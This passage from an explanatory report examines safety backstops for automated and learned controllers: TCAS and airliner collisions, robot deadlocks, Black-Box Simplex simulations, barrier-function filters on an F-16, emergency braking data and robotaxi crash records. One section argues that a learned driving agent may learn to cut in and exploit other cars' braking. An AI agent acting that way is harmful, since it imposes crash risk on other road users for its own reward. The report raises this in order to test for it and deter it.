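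Aviation authorities then changed both the rules and the software. In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller orders otherwise, and the International Civil Aviation Organization strengthened its procedures accordingly from November 2003. TCAS could already reverse an instruction during an encounter, but it did not do so over Überlingen. An update that engineers had developed before the accident would have reversed the instructions, and the aircraft would have separated if the Boeing's crew had then climbed. According to the FAA, version 7.1, which allows more reversals when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending, came out in June 2008.

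A third party can still intervene even when the order of priority is clear. Near Fribourg in 2011, an airliner and a business jet both began to follow their TCAS instructions. Nine seconds later, a controller told the business jet to descend. Its crew obeyed, and TCAS had to reverse both instructions. The BFU had recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, and some countries now do this. Companies that let remote staff direct their driverless vehicles face the same design problem, because a remote order can contradict a manoeuvre that two vehicles have already agreed on.

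### Two robots in a corridor

Two machines can also deadlock, each waiting for the other to move. Suppose two delivery robots, each 0.7 metres wide, meet in a corridor 1.5 metres wide. Even if both scraped along the walls, only 10 centimetres would remain between them. Each robot's backstop detects an obstacle ahead and stops the robot until the other one moves, so both stay there until someone intervenes. Both backstops have worked correctly, so a record of collisions would not show the deadlock.

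In a wider corridor, the robots may instead both steer to the same side, stop, and both steer back. Computer scientists call this a livelock, because the machines keep moving without making progress. Copies of the same learned agent are especially prone to it, because identical networks that receive mirror-image inputs may give mirror-image commands again and again. Small sensor errors will often break the symmetry, but designers can't rely on that.

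Two robots blocking each other in a corridor can deliberately break the deadlock with random choices. Each tosses a coin to decide whether to wait or back out. With probability ½, exactly one backs out, which ends the conflict. Otherwise they try again. This takes two rounds on average, or half a minute if a round takes 15 seconds. The chance that they are still stuck after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

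Random choices work less well in larger groups. If n robots meet at a junction and each moves with probability p, the chance that exactly one moves is

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If four robots are waiting and each moves with probability p = ½, the chance that exactly one moves in a given round is 25%. The best choice is p = 1/n, where n is the number of robots waiting. The chance is then 42% for four robots and stays above about 37% for any number. But each robot then needs a count of the others waiting, and in the other rounds either none moves or several move and have to stop again.

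A priority rule avoids these wasted rounds. The robot with the lower serial number could go first, much as TCAS uses transponder addresses. The robots then have to exchange or display their numbers. In a busy building, a robot with a high number may wait a long time, so designers might raise its priority the longer it waits. Rules based only on position can fail too. If four cars reach a crossroads together and each must give way to the car on its right, none of them is allowed to go.

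The robot that gives way also needs somewhere to go. In the corridor it has to reverse, perhaps for 20 metres, and it needs rear sensors to do this safely. If a third robot has stopped behind it, the priority rule has no effect until that robot reverses too.

A central coordinator can prevent the meeting by reserving the corridor for one robot at a time, but this reduces capacity. If the corridor is 30 metres long and robots move at 1 m/s, at most 120 can pass in an hour, or somewhat more if several travel in the same direction as a convoy. The coordinator also can't control visitors with trolleys or another company's robots, so the backstops still have to work without it. If the coordinator fails, every robot that depends on it may stop at once.

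### Robots and fighter jets crossing a circle

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues tested a centrally coordinated backstop in simulation, using Black-Box Simplex, the design that always keeps a checked plan in reserve. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, or machines under computer control.) The robots started evenly spaced around a circle, and each had to reach the opposite side, so their direct paths all crossed in the middle.

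The original version treats the whole group as one machine. If the next plan is unsafe for any pair of robots, every robot switches to its stored plan, which moves it outward. Two robots on one side of the circle can therefore send a dozen others away from their targets. To avoid this, the researchers developed command blending:

1. The decision module checks the new plan for the whole group.
2. If the plan fails, the module picks one robot, usually from a pair in conflict, and gives it its stored commands.
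3. The module checks the mixed plan.
4. If that fails too, it switches another robot, and so on.

In the worst case, every robot uses its stored commands. The module already checked that combination at an earlier step, so the safety proof still holds. The table shows the average share of robots that reached or came very close to their targets within 200 steps (one minute of simulated time).

| Robots | All switch together | Only some switch |
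|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

Without blending, the larger groups fell into a pattern similar to a livelock. The stored plan moved the robots apart, the main controller took over again and steered them back toward the middle, and the next plan failed again. With 13 robots, they ended an average of about 32 units from their targets. The circle in the other tests was 20 units across, so if these runs used the same one, the robots finished farther from their targets than they started.

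The safety check partly explains why larger groups do so badly. It requires every plan to end with no two robots on straight paths that cross, even if they would reach the crossing at different times. One pair on crossing paths is enough to reject a plan, and the number of pairs rises from 55 with 11 robots to 120 with 16.

The improvement from blending is too large to be chance, though the sample is smaller than the 20 runs per setting that Sheikhi and colleagues report. Their averages and spreads without blending match 5 successes in 12 runs for 11 robots and 1 success in 12 runs for 12 robots, with either all of the robots or none arriving in each run. In an earlier result from *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 12 robots all reached their targets without blending. Unless the settings differed, that run was unusually good.

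The second experiment used simulated F-16s flying at 807 feet per second toward the middle of a circle. Their avoidance system, a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family for unmanned aircraft, tells an aircraft to turn left or right. Researchers have mostly analysed this system with two aircraft. For larger groups, each F-16 ran one copy for each of the other aircraft and followed the closest turn instruction. The table compares the networks on their own and inside Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

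| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 277 ft | At least 1,500 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The system designed for two aircraft failed when a third was added. A turn that avoids one neighbour can lead toward another, and nothing in the pairwise instructions prevents this. With four aircraft, the networks kept them all safe, but with larger detours than necessary. Black-Box Simplex checks the whole group's paths, so it could reject bad combinations and allow closer passes. In the runs with 7 and 15 aircraft, the aircraft ended up, without being programmed to, circling the middle as if it were a roundabout.

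In the run with 15 aircraft, the closest pair had only half a foot to spare. That is enough in a simulation that predicts every path exactly, but real aircraft would need a margin for wind and position errors. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. The researchers' laptop could simulate 110 seconds of flight between decisions, or about 7 seconds for each of 15 aircraft. An F-16 turning at 3 degrees per second changes its heading by about 22 degrees in that time, so the simulation would be too short to check a full avoidance manoeuvre. Several computers could share the work, but they would all need the same up-to-date information about every aircraft.

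In both experiments, one decision module had the positions of all the machines and could command them all. This is realistic for a single company's warehouse, but not for a street where several companies' cars meet.

### Backstops without a central planner

Decentralised designs put a separate backstop in each machine, and Sheikhi and colleagues describe two. In distributed Simplex, each machine decides for itself when to switch controllers, using a control barrier function. The other design uses shields, which correct an agent's unsafe actions. Each machine's shield finds an alternative path for it and adjusts its priority relative to the others, but the design assumes that each machine has information about the others' intended actions.

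With barrier functions, the machines also have to divide the work of avoiding each other. Suppose two robots drive straight at each other at 2 m/s, 5 metres apart, and each can brake at up to 2 m/s². A suitable barrier function is the gap minus both braking distances:

h = d − v₁²/(2b) − v₂²/(2b)

Each robot needs 1 metre to stop, so h is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 metres. As in the earlier filter example, h may fall by at most a quarter in each half-second step, which is 0.75 metres here. If both robots hold their speed, h falls by 2 metres in one step, 1 metre for each robot, so they have to slow down.

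If the robots split the allowance equally, each may use 0.375 metres, and braking at about 1.1 m/s² is enough to stay within that limit. Neither robot needs the other's plan, as long as both filters apply the same split.

If the second robot instead has no filter and holds its speed, it uses up 1 metre by itself, which is more than the whole allowance. Even if the first robot brakes fully and adds nothing, the total is still 1 metre, so no command satisfies its filter's condition. If it brakes fully anyway, it stops after one second, and the other robot hits it one second later. Stopping prevents a machine from driving into others, but gives it little protection against being hit.

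A more cautious filter could treat every neighbour as if it had no filter. The robots would have to begin avoiding each other much earlier, and in a narrow corridor they would need to reverse. Zongo and Wei's drone filters used the simpler assumption that every neighbour will keep its speed, but this is not safe. Equal sharing is therefore attractive, but it requires a common standard, or at least a way to detect which machines follow it.

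### Can an agent exploit other machines' brakes?

Reliable avoidance also gives other agents a reason to push in. Suppose a learned driver gains 2 points by cutting into a small gap and loses 1,000 points in a crash. The car behind has a backstop that fails to brake in time with probability m. The expected gain from cutting in is

2 − 1,000m

This is positive if m is below 1 in 500. If the other car's backstop fails 1 time in 100, the agent loses 8 points on average by cutting in, so it learns to wait. If the backstop fails 1 time in 1,000, the agent gains 1 point on average and learns to cut in. Every cut-in then carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of a crash that waiting would have avoided. So improving one car's backstop can make another car's agent more aggressive.

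Cautious following distances create many such opportunities. In the earlier example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety required a gap of about 40 metres at 20 m/s. If a car 5 metres long moves into the middle of that gap, it leaves 17.5 metres behind it. The rear car has to fall back by 22.5 metres, which delays it by only about 1.1 seconds. One cut-in is a small nuisance, but a car that drops back each time opens a new gap for the next driver.

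This is an argument from incentives, and the experiments above do not test it, because none of their agents had the chance to learn that a neighbour would get out of its way. Zongo and Wei's drones trained without filters. A central controller plans for the robots in the circle experiments, and the F-16s just fly toward waypoints.

A direct test would train two copies of the same agent, one among cars that reliably brake for it and one among cars that sometimes don't. If agents learn to exploit the braking, the first copy should cause more hard braking when both drive in the same traffic. The test should count interventions by the other cars, because the exploiting agent's own record may look excellent.

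Developers could also penalise an agent for making others brake hard. In the example with the good backstop, any penalty above 1 point outweighs the gain from cutting in. But the agent can have a good reason to cause hard braking, such as stopping for a child, and too large a penalty would teach it never to merge in dense traffic. Training among neighbours that sometimes fail to yield is another option, but it helps only if they fail often enough for the agent to learn from it.

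### When a whole fleet stops

One stationary car blocks a lane. A hundred can block a district. Suppose each of 100 cars has a 1% chance of stopping in traffic during a given hour, for unrelated reasons. On average, one car stops. The chance that at least five stop is about 0.3%, and the chance that at least ten stop is about 1 in 13 million. The chance that all of them stop is

0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰

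which means that it will never happen.

Now suppose all the cars depend on one server that fails in 1 hour out of 1,000 and stops every car when it does. If each car also has a 0.9% chance each hour of stopping for other reasons, its total chance is still about 1%. But the whole fleet stops about once every 1,000 hours, or roughly every six weeks of continuous operation. Nobody could detect the difference by studying one car, because each car stops as often as before.

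On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and obstructed traffic. The company suspended its service. It explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers.

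The power cut and the stationary cars are well established. The backlog is the company's own explanation, though a plausible one. A power cut can also weaken mobile networks, which may have slowed the requests further, but this is conjecture. The cars were waiting for permission to continue, so collision-avoidance backstops don't seem to have caused the stops.

Suppose five staff members handle the fleet's confirmation requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they answer 10 a minute. On a normal day, the fleet sends 2 requests a minute and hardly any car has to wait. If 100 cars reach dark traffic lights at about the same time, the last one waits 10 minutes. If the next light is dark too, that car joins the queue again. The confirmation rule is cautious for one car, but it makes all the cars wait for the same five people.

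Robotaxis also came to a halt together in Wuhan, China, in 2026. The arithmetic above practically rules out coincidence in a mass stoppage, but it doesn't show what the shared cause was. A server failure, a lost mobile connection, a faulty software update and a deliberate stop command could all look the same to a bystander, so picking one without further evidence is a guess. Investigators could narrow down the cause by checking which cars kept driving. If only cars with the newest software stopped, the update is the likely cause. If cars stopped only in one district, a local network or map fault is more likely.

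Operators can reduce the number of cars that stop for the same reason. If they install an update on 5 of 100 cars first, a fault that appears quickly stops only those five. They can also give each car enough software on board to finish a short drive and park when it loses its connection. But if 100 cars look for a space in the same few streets, most won't find one, and the operator may do better to let some continue slowly to a depot.

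## What does the record show about layered protection?

A backstop is worth having if machines collide less often with it. Most of the evidence comes from backstops for human drivers and pilots, which have been in service for years. Flight tests of newer filters more closely resemble use with learned agents, but these tests are much smaller. Robotaxis put learned agents into real traffic, but their published crash comparisons cover the whole vehicle rather than the backstop alone.

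### Emergency braking beside human drivers

The largest US study of automatic emergency braking comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the road-safety regulator NHTSA pool their data. The PARTS report from January 2025 covers about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 49% less often than comparable cars without it. The reduction was 46% for the oldest models and 52% for the newest.

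Buyers chose these cars themselves, and people who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully or cover fewer miles. To allow for this, researchers also count a type of crash that emergency braking should not affect, such as being hit from behind. The table shows the method with invented numbers.

| Cars | Ran into the car ahead | Were hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without emergency braking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
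| With emergency braking | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

The ratio falls by half, so the estimated reduction is 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining risk is

0.5 × e^(±1.96s), with s = √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000 + 1/500 + 1/1,000)

Here s is about 0.07, so the true reduction is probably between 43% and 56%. With a hundred times as many crashes, the interval narrows to between 49% and 51%. So flaws in the comparison matter more than chance in a study as large as the PARTS one.

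The estimate may be flawed because needless braking can cause the comparison crashes. If it raised the number of equipped cars hit from behind from 1,000 to 1,050, the ratio would fall to 0.476, and the estimated reduction would rise to 52%. The extra crashes caused by the system would make it look safer. The effect is small in this example, but it could be considerable for a backstop that often brakes for no reason.

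The results for pedestrians are weaker. PARTS found a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. In 2022, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated a reduction of about 27% in pedestrian crashes. She found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, at speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. About three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so the system seems to help least in conditions where many pedestrians die. Both studies count crashes, so they don't measure any benefit from a car braking from 50 km/h to 20 km/h before it hits someone.

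It is tempting to conclude that emergency braking would also halve the rear-end crashes of a learned agent. But the benefit depends on why the main controller misses a hazard. Suppose 90% of human misses come from inattention, and emergency braking prevents 55% of those crashes, because the car ahead is in plain view of the radar. The other 10% involve hazards that are hard to detect, and the system prevents only 5% of those. The total is

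0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

or 50%. A learned agent doesn't look at its phone. If all its misses involve hazards that are hard to detect, the same system prevents only 5% of them. The agent might also miss things that a radar detects easily, in which case the benefit could exceed 50%. The human figures can't settle this. They also include drivers who braked because the system warned them, and a warning chime is no use to a learned agent unless engineers connect it to one of the agent's inputs.

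### Avoidance instructions beside airline crews

Mid-air collisions of airliners are too rare to count in the same way, so researchers simulate encounters. They express the result as a risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In an early evaluation of TCAS, Chludzinski (1999) compared each simulated encounter with the "planned encounter", in which TCAS was absent. An encounter counted as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft were at most 100 feet apart vertically at their closest point.

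This comparison also includes collisions that the backstop causes. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 planned encounters end in a near mid-air collision without TCAS. With TCAS, 15 of these remain and its instructions cause 3 new ones among the other 900, so the risk ratio is 18/100, or 0.18. International standards allow a ratio of at most 0.18 in a standard set of encounters when the other aircraft has no such system, and at most 0.04 when both aircraft have one and both crews follow it.

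Those limits assume that crews respond as instructed. Flight Safety Foundation quotes an FAA circular's warning that a late or reluctant response could greatly reduce the protection or cancel it. If crews ignored one instruction in five, and each ignored instruction left the full risk in place, a ratio of 0.18 would rise to about 0.34. The wording of an instruction also affects how crews respond. Some crews told to adjust their vertical speed changed it in the wrong direction. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes changes in TCAS version 7.1 that make this mistake less likely.

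A backstop that moves the controls itself avoids these losses, which is one reason to expect more from a backstop beside a learned agent. But a crew can refuse a dangerous instruction, such as a descent toward a mountain, so an automatic backstop needs its own check for dangerous maneuvers.

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites FAA studies that found ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS on large aircraft, improved safety by 20% and produced 65% fewer alerts. The studies compared the two systems in simulations based on real encounters. If the 20% means a fifth fewer near mid-air collisions, a risk ratio of 0.18 would fall to about 0.14. The drop in alerts may matter more, because crews who receive fewer needless instructions have less reason to distrust the necessary ones. No airline had put ACAS Xa into service by the time of the report, so there are no operational results.

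A new system can do better on average and still do worse in some encounters. While ACAS X was still in development, Lee and colleagues ran it side by side with TCAS in simulation and used reinforcement learning to search for the most probable encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. Random sampling would need far more runs to find these encounters, because both systems handle most encounters well, but the search can't prove that none remain.

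### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a regional airliner and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington and fell into the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The airliner had TCAS, which was receiving the helicopter's position and altitude. Nineteen seconds before the collision, it announced "Traffic, traffic", but it did not instruct the crew to climb or descend.

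TCAS blocks all avoidance instructions when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground. The airline trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic warning alone, and the warning didn't indicate where to look. The pilots were also busy lining up with a short runway at night. The helicopter had no collision-avoidance system of its own.

The NTSB concludes that TCAS worked as designed and that its design made it ineffective. TCAS stops giving instructions below a certain height, a limit that dates from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground triggered instructions in landing aircraft. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes these needless instructions easier to avoid, but the limit has not changed. When investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what height the instructions stop, only one knew.

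MIT Lincoln Laboratory then simulated the encounter with other equipment and lower height limits. It ran each version at least 100 times with different position errors, and assumed that pilots ignored warnings but followed instructions after five seconds. It counted a near mid-air collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

| Change | Reduction in the risk of a near mid-air collision |
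|---|---|
| TCAS gives instructions down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa replaces TCAS and gives instructions down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| Helicopter has ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters still in development | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa with its present limits would have warned the crew about eight seconds earlier but, like TCAS, given no instruction. The height limit therefore mattered more here than the choice of system. However, the large percentages apply only to this encounter and don't account for the needless instructions that a lower limit would cause at other airports.

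The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study lower limits before requiring them. A team at RTCA, which writes the technical standards, is also examining the change, and NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* collected pilots' opinions on it. In one of NASA's scenarios, an aircraft that has just taken off receives an instruction to level off at 600 feet. In a similar scenario with the present limits, the instruction comes at 1,100 feet. Levelling off at 600 feet may avoid a helicopter above, but it also keeps a heavily loaded aircraft close to the ground.

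The collision had larger causes than TCAS, above all a helicopter route very close to a landing path and heavy reliance on pilots seeing each other. For the record of backstops, it shows that a good risk ratio says nothing about situations in which the system is inactive. Suppose 10% of the collision risk lies below the height limit and the ratio is 0.18 everywhere else. The overall ratio is

0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.26

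so more than a third of the remaining risk comes from the tenth that TCAS does not cover. Robots and cars have similar gaps, such as speeds below which their emergency braking switches off.

### Aircraft that Auto GCAS recovered

By the early 2020s, public counts credited Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s away from the ground, with saving at least ten aircraft and eleven pilots. Each case is fairly strong evidence that the system prevented a crash. Because the ground doesn't react, engineers can take the recorded path, remove the recovery and calculate where the aircraft would have hit. When the pilot was unconscious, as in the 2016 rescue, almost certainly nobody else would have pulled the aircraft up.

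Other cases are less clear, since a conscious pilot might have recovered half a second later. A count of rescues also leaves out the dives in which the system failed. Even if it had never failed, ten successes in ten dives would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

If the system failed in more than 26% of dives, the chance of ten successes in a row would be below 5%. The simulations and flight tests behind Auto GCAS make a failure rate as high as 26% implausible, but the ten rescues alone can't rule it out.

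Auto GCAS would probably transfer to a learned pilot better than emergency braking would to a learned driver, because its calculation doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving. This holds only if the learned pilot and Auto GCAS don't get the same wrong altitude from a shared sensor.

### A barrier function on a fighter jet

The filter in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* was built to supervise machine-learned pilots as well as human ones. In September 2024, its developers tested it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can fly under experimental software. They published the results in March 2026. As far as they know, the test was the first time a control barrier function had flown on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

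The filter works in three steps:

1. It simulates the backup action, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, from the aircraft's current state.
2. It calculates h, the smallest margin to any limit during that turn.
3. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup controller's command.

The formula for the mix is

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

The number β sets how late the filter intervenes. When the margin h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At h = 0, λ is 1 and the backup controller has full control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is measured in seconds and β is 0.1. The pilot rolls toward a forbidden area at 20 degrees per second, and the backup controller commands a roll away from it at 10 degrees per second.

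| Margin h | Backup's share λ | Resulting roll |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 5% | 18.5° per second toward the area |
| 10 s | 37% | 9° per second toward the area |
| 3 s | 74% | 2° per second away from it |
| 0 s | 100% | 10° per second away from it |

Mixing needs much less computation than the usual optimisation, but it changes the command slightly even far from the limit. In the flights, the developers saw the filter become active relatively far from the altitude floor.

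Over five flights, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position, sometimes all three at once. The filter met all 14 test points. In one run, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed first at the ceiling and then at the floor. G-force briefly exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g because the controls responded less simply than the model assumed. The software enforced the g-limits by cutting off any command above the maximum, so that part of the test provides little evidence about barrier functions.

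Near the floor, the aircraft also bobbed up and down. Each time the backup controller pushed it away from the floor, the margin grew, and the pilot regained control and pushed it down again. Giving the backup controller a larger share of control would reduce the bobbing, but the developers wanted the pilot to keep some control. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the filter had no limit to prevent this. The developers suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

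A pilot who keeps steering at the boundary probably tests the filter harder than a learned agent that has no reason to cross it. But an agent could be harder to supervise in other ways. The proof behind the filter assumes that an automatic controller's command changes smoothly enough with the aircraft's state. A network that picks from a short list of manoeuvres breaks this assumption, because a tiny change in its inputs can switch it from a hard left turn to a hard right one.

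The flights also did not test collision avoidance. A boundary in the air stays where it is, while another aircraft moves and may react. The developers list avoidance of nearby aircraft as future work. (The lead developer is also chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops such safety software for robots, so an independent repeat would be useful.)

### Simulated and learned fighter pilots

In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) had already added other aircraft in simulation. Their filter keeps an aircraft away from its neighbours and a forbidden area by making it accelerate, pitch and roll. They tested the filter on a simple model and a more detailed one. As with quadrotors, a barrier function based only on distance would not work, so they built the aircraft's slower responses into the function.

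However, their proof doesn't account for limits on how hard the aircraft can turn or accelerate. The researchers tuned the filter to keep its commands reasonable in the simulations, but the guarantee would not hold if a real encounter needed a harder turn than the aircraft can make. The main controller in their formulation can be one that follows a planned path, so the results don't depend on a learned agent either.

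The F-16 simulation by Sheikhi and colleagues used neural networks as the main controllers. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, and adding Black-Box Simplex prevented it. This is direct evidence that a backstop can correct learned controllers, though only in simulation.

Learned agents have also flown the real X-62A, making 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In that final month they flew simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, at distances down to 2,000 feet. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the agent off, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights.

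The X-62A dogfights are encouraging, but they don't show what a backstop contributed. The aircraft also has automatic safety trips, which disengage experimental software when the aircraft exceeds preset limits and return control to the safety pilot. DARPA's announcement of the dogfights gives no count of trips, so it is unclear whether safety depended heavily on the trips or the agents stayed within the limits by themselves, in which case the flights hardly tested this layer. The human opponent was also trying to avoid a collision.

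### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Waymo's robotaxis have by far the largest public record of a learned agent in traffic. In 2025, Waymo researchers compared the robotaxis' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% less frequent, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. Injury crashes with another vehicle at junctions were 96% less frequent, with an interval from 87% to 99%. By 2026, the record had grown to about 170 million miles.

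The researchers work for the company whose cars they assess, though others can check the public crash reports. Human crash rates are harder to measure, because drivers don't report every minor crash to the police. Underreporting is a smaller problem for serious injuries, where the difference between the cars and human drivers is also large. Only a very large error in the estimated human rate could account for all of an 85% reduction.

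This is good evidence that the whole vehicle is safer than an average human driver on those roads. Waymo has described independent collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car when the main system fails to respond. But the comparison doesn't separate their effect from the effects of the agent, the sensors, the remote staff or the choice of streets. The table shows three hypothetical vehicles with the same crash record.

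| Hazards the agent misses | Share of those that the backstop also misses | Hazards that cause a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | All | 1 in a million |

Switching off the backstop would multiply collisions by a thousand in the first vehicle, but in the third it would leave collisions unchanged and spare passengers some needless braking. Driving more miles would make the last column more accurate but would never distinguish the three vehicles.

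The comparison with human drivers doesn't isolate the effect of a second layer either, because many of those drivers also had emergency braking. If the crash rate falls after a software update, the company may have improved the agent, the backstop or both.

Controlled comparisons of a learned agent with and without a backstop come mostly from simulations, and their results differ. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, the backstop prevented every collision with an obstacle that the agent had missed. But Zongo and Wei's filter did not measurably reduce near mid-air collisions between drones. Much of the difference may be due to the drones moving while the obstacle was stationary.

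### Measuring the backstop's share

Engineers could measure the backstop's contribution without switching it off on public roads. They would replay each real intervention in simulation with the backstop removed, as Chludzinski did with TCAS encounters:

1. Reconstruct the positions and speeds of everyone involved just before the intervention.
2. Start the simulation from there with the agent running and the backstop off.
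3. Repeat it many times with different plausible reactions from the other people.
4. Calculate the share of runs that end in a collision.

If 70 of 100 simulated runs without the intervention end in a collision, the intervention counts as 0.7 prevented collisions. The agent has to keep running in the simulation because it might have braked by itself a moment later. If it were left out, nearly every early intervention would look necessary.

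The third step is the hardest. A pedestrian who stepped back onto the kerb may have done so because the car braked. If the simulation replays the pedestrian's recorded steps, the car passes safely without the backstop, and the intervention looks unnecessary. Engineers therefore need a model of how people react, and the result is only as accurate as that model. Auto GCAS hardly has this problem, so its rescues are easier to interpret than a robotaxi's emergency stops.

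Replaying interventions also covers only the hazards the backstop responded to. To find the ones it missed, engineers have to add the collisions and near misses in which it did nothing. Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 interventions over 10 million miles, and replays show that 40 of them prevented a collision. The backstop also failed to prevent 2 other collisions that it should have prevented.

The backstop then caught 40 of the agent's 42 misses, or 95%. With so few cases, its true failure rate could be from about 1% to 16%. The other 960 interventions were needless, roughly one every 10,000 miles. If they caused 3 rear-end crashes, the backstop prevented a net 37 collisions. Those 3 crashes might be more or less serious than the 40 it prevented, so a full comparison would also weigh injuries, including those from sudden stops.

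The FAA monitors the instructions that TCAS gives in ordinary traffic. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, used this monitoring to study instructions given to aircraft that were 500 or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Some aviation organisations wanted fewer of these instructions because crews and controllers often saw them as unnecessary. Monitoring like this shows how often a backstop intervenes in real traffic, which simulated encounters can't show.

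Logs help only if someone uses them. Between April 2023 and March 2025, ground receivers recorded about 15 TCAS instructions a month within 10 nautical miles of Reagan National Airport. Radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 showed 348 encounters in which a helicopter on one of two routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane. According to the NTSB, the FAA had access to many such data sources but had not identified the danger. Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had triggered an instruction in another aircraft. One operator that found out changed its procedures.

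Robotaxi companies would face a similar problem with automatic interventions in other people's cars. If a robotaxi cuts in front of a car and that car brakes automatically, the robotaxi's own log may contain nothing unusual.

### The evidence by setting

| Setting | Main controller | Backstop | Result | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US roads | Human driver | Automatic emergency braking | About 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead; 9% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles | The benefit for an agent that misses different hazards |
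| Simulated airliner encounters | Human crew | TCAS | Standards allow at most 18% of the original risk when the other aircraft has no system | Protection when crews respond late or the aircraft is near the ground |
| Simulated airliner encounters | Human crew | ACAS Xa | 20% safer than TCAS, with 65% fewer alerts | Performance in service |
| F-16s in service | Human pilot | Auto GCAS | At least ten aircraft saved | The failure rate, or protection against anything that moves |
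| X-62A test flights | Human pilot | Filter that mixes in a backup turn | All 14 test points met | Collision avoidance, or supervision of a learned agent |
| Simulated F-16s | Neural networks | Black-Box Simplex | 15 aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart | Performance with wind, position errors and limited computing time |
| Simulated car | Learned agent | Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex | No collisions with a missed obstacle in the car's lane | Moving obstacles and sensor faults |
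| Simulated drones | Learned agents | Barrier-function filter | No measurable drop in near mid-air collisions | Whether better forecasts of the neighbours would help |
| Waymo robotaxis | Learned agent | Independent collision-avoidance systems | 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers | How much of the reduction comes from the backstop |

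## How can the combination be tested and certified?

A manufacturer has to decide whether a machine is safe enough long before it has a record like Waymo's. The approach that needs the least testing is to test the agent and the backstop separately and multiply their failure rates. The result is correct only if the two fail independently.

If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n trials without a failure leave plausible, at 95% confidence:

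p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) In the table, each trial is one real hazard.

| Claim to support | Hazards needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| The agent misses at most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| The backstop misses at most 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Both miss at most 1 in a million | 3 million |

The two separate tests need 30,300 hazards, about a hundredth as many as the joint test. They need fewer only because they assume that the agent and the backstop fail independently, which neither test checks. As with Mobileye's two channels, testing the backstop only on hazards that the agent has missed doesn't reduce the number needed, because the agent has to meet 3 million hazards to miss 300.

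Even 3 million hazards is an optimistic figure, because it assumes the machine has no failures during the test. A machine whose true joint failure rate is exactly 1 in a million has only a 5% chance of passing, and a machine ten times better still fails the test about a quarter of the time. After one failure, the test has to continue to about 4.7 million hazards. If the developers then retrain the agent, the joint result no longer applies, though the backstop's own result does.

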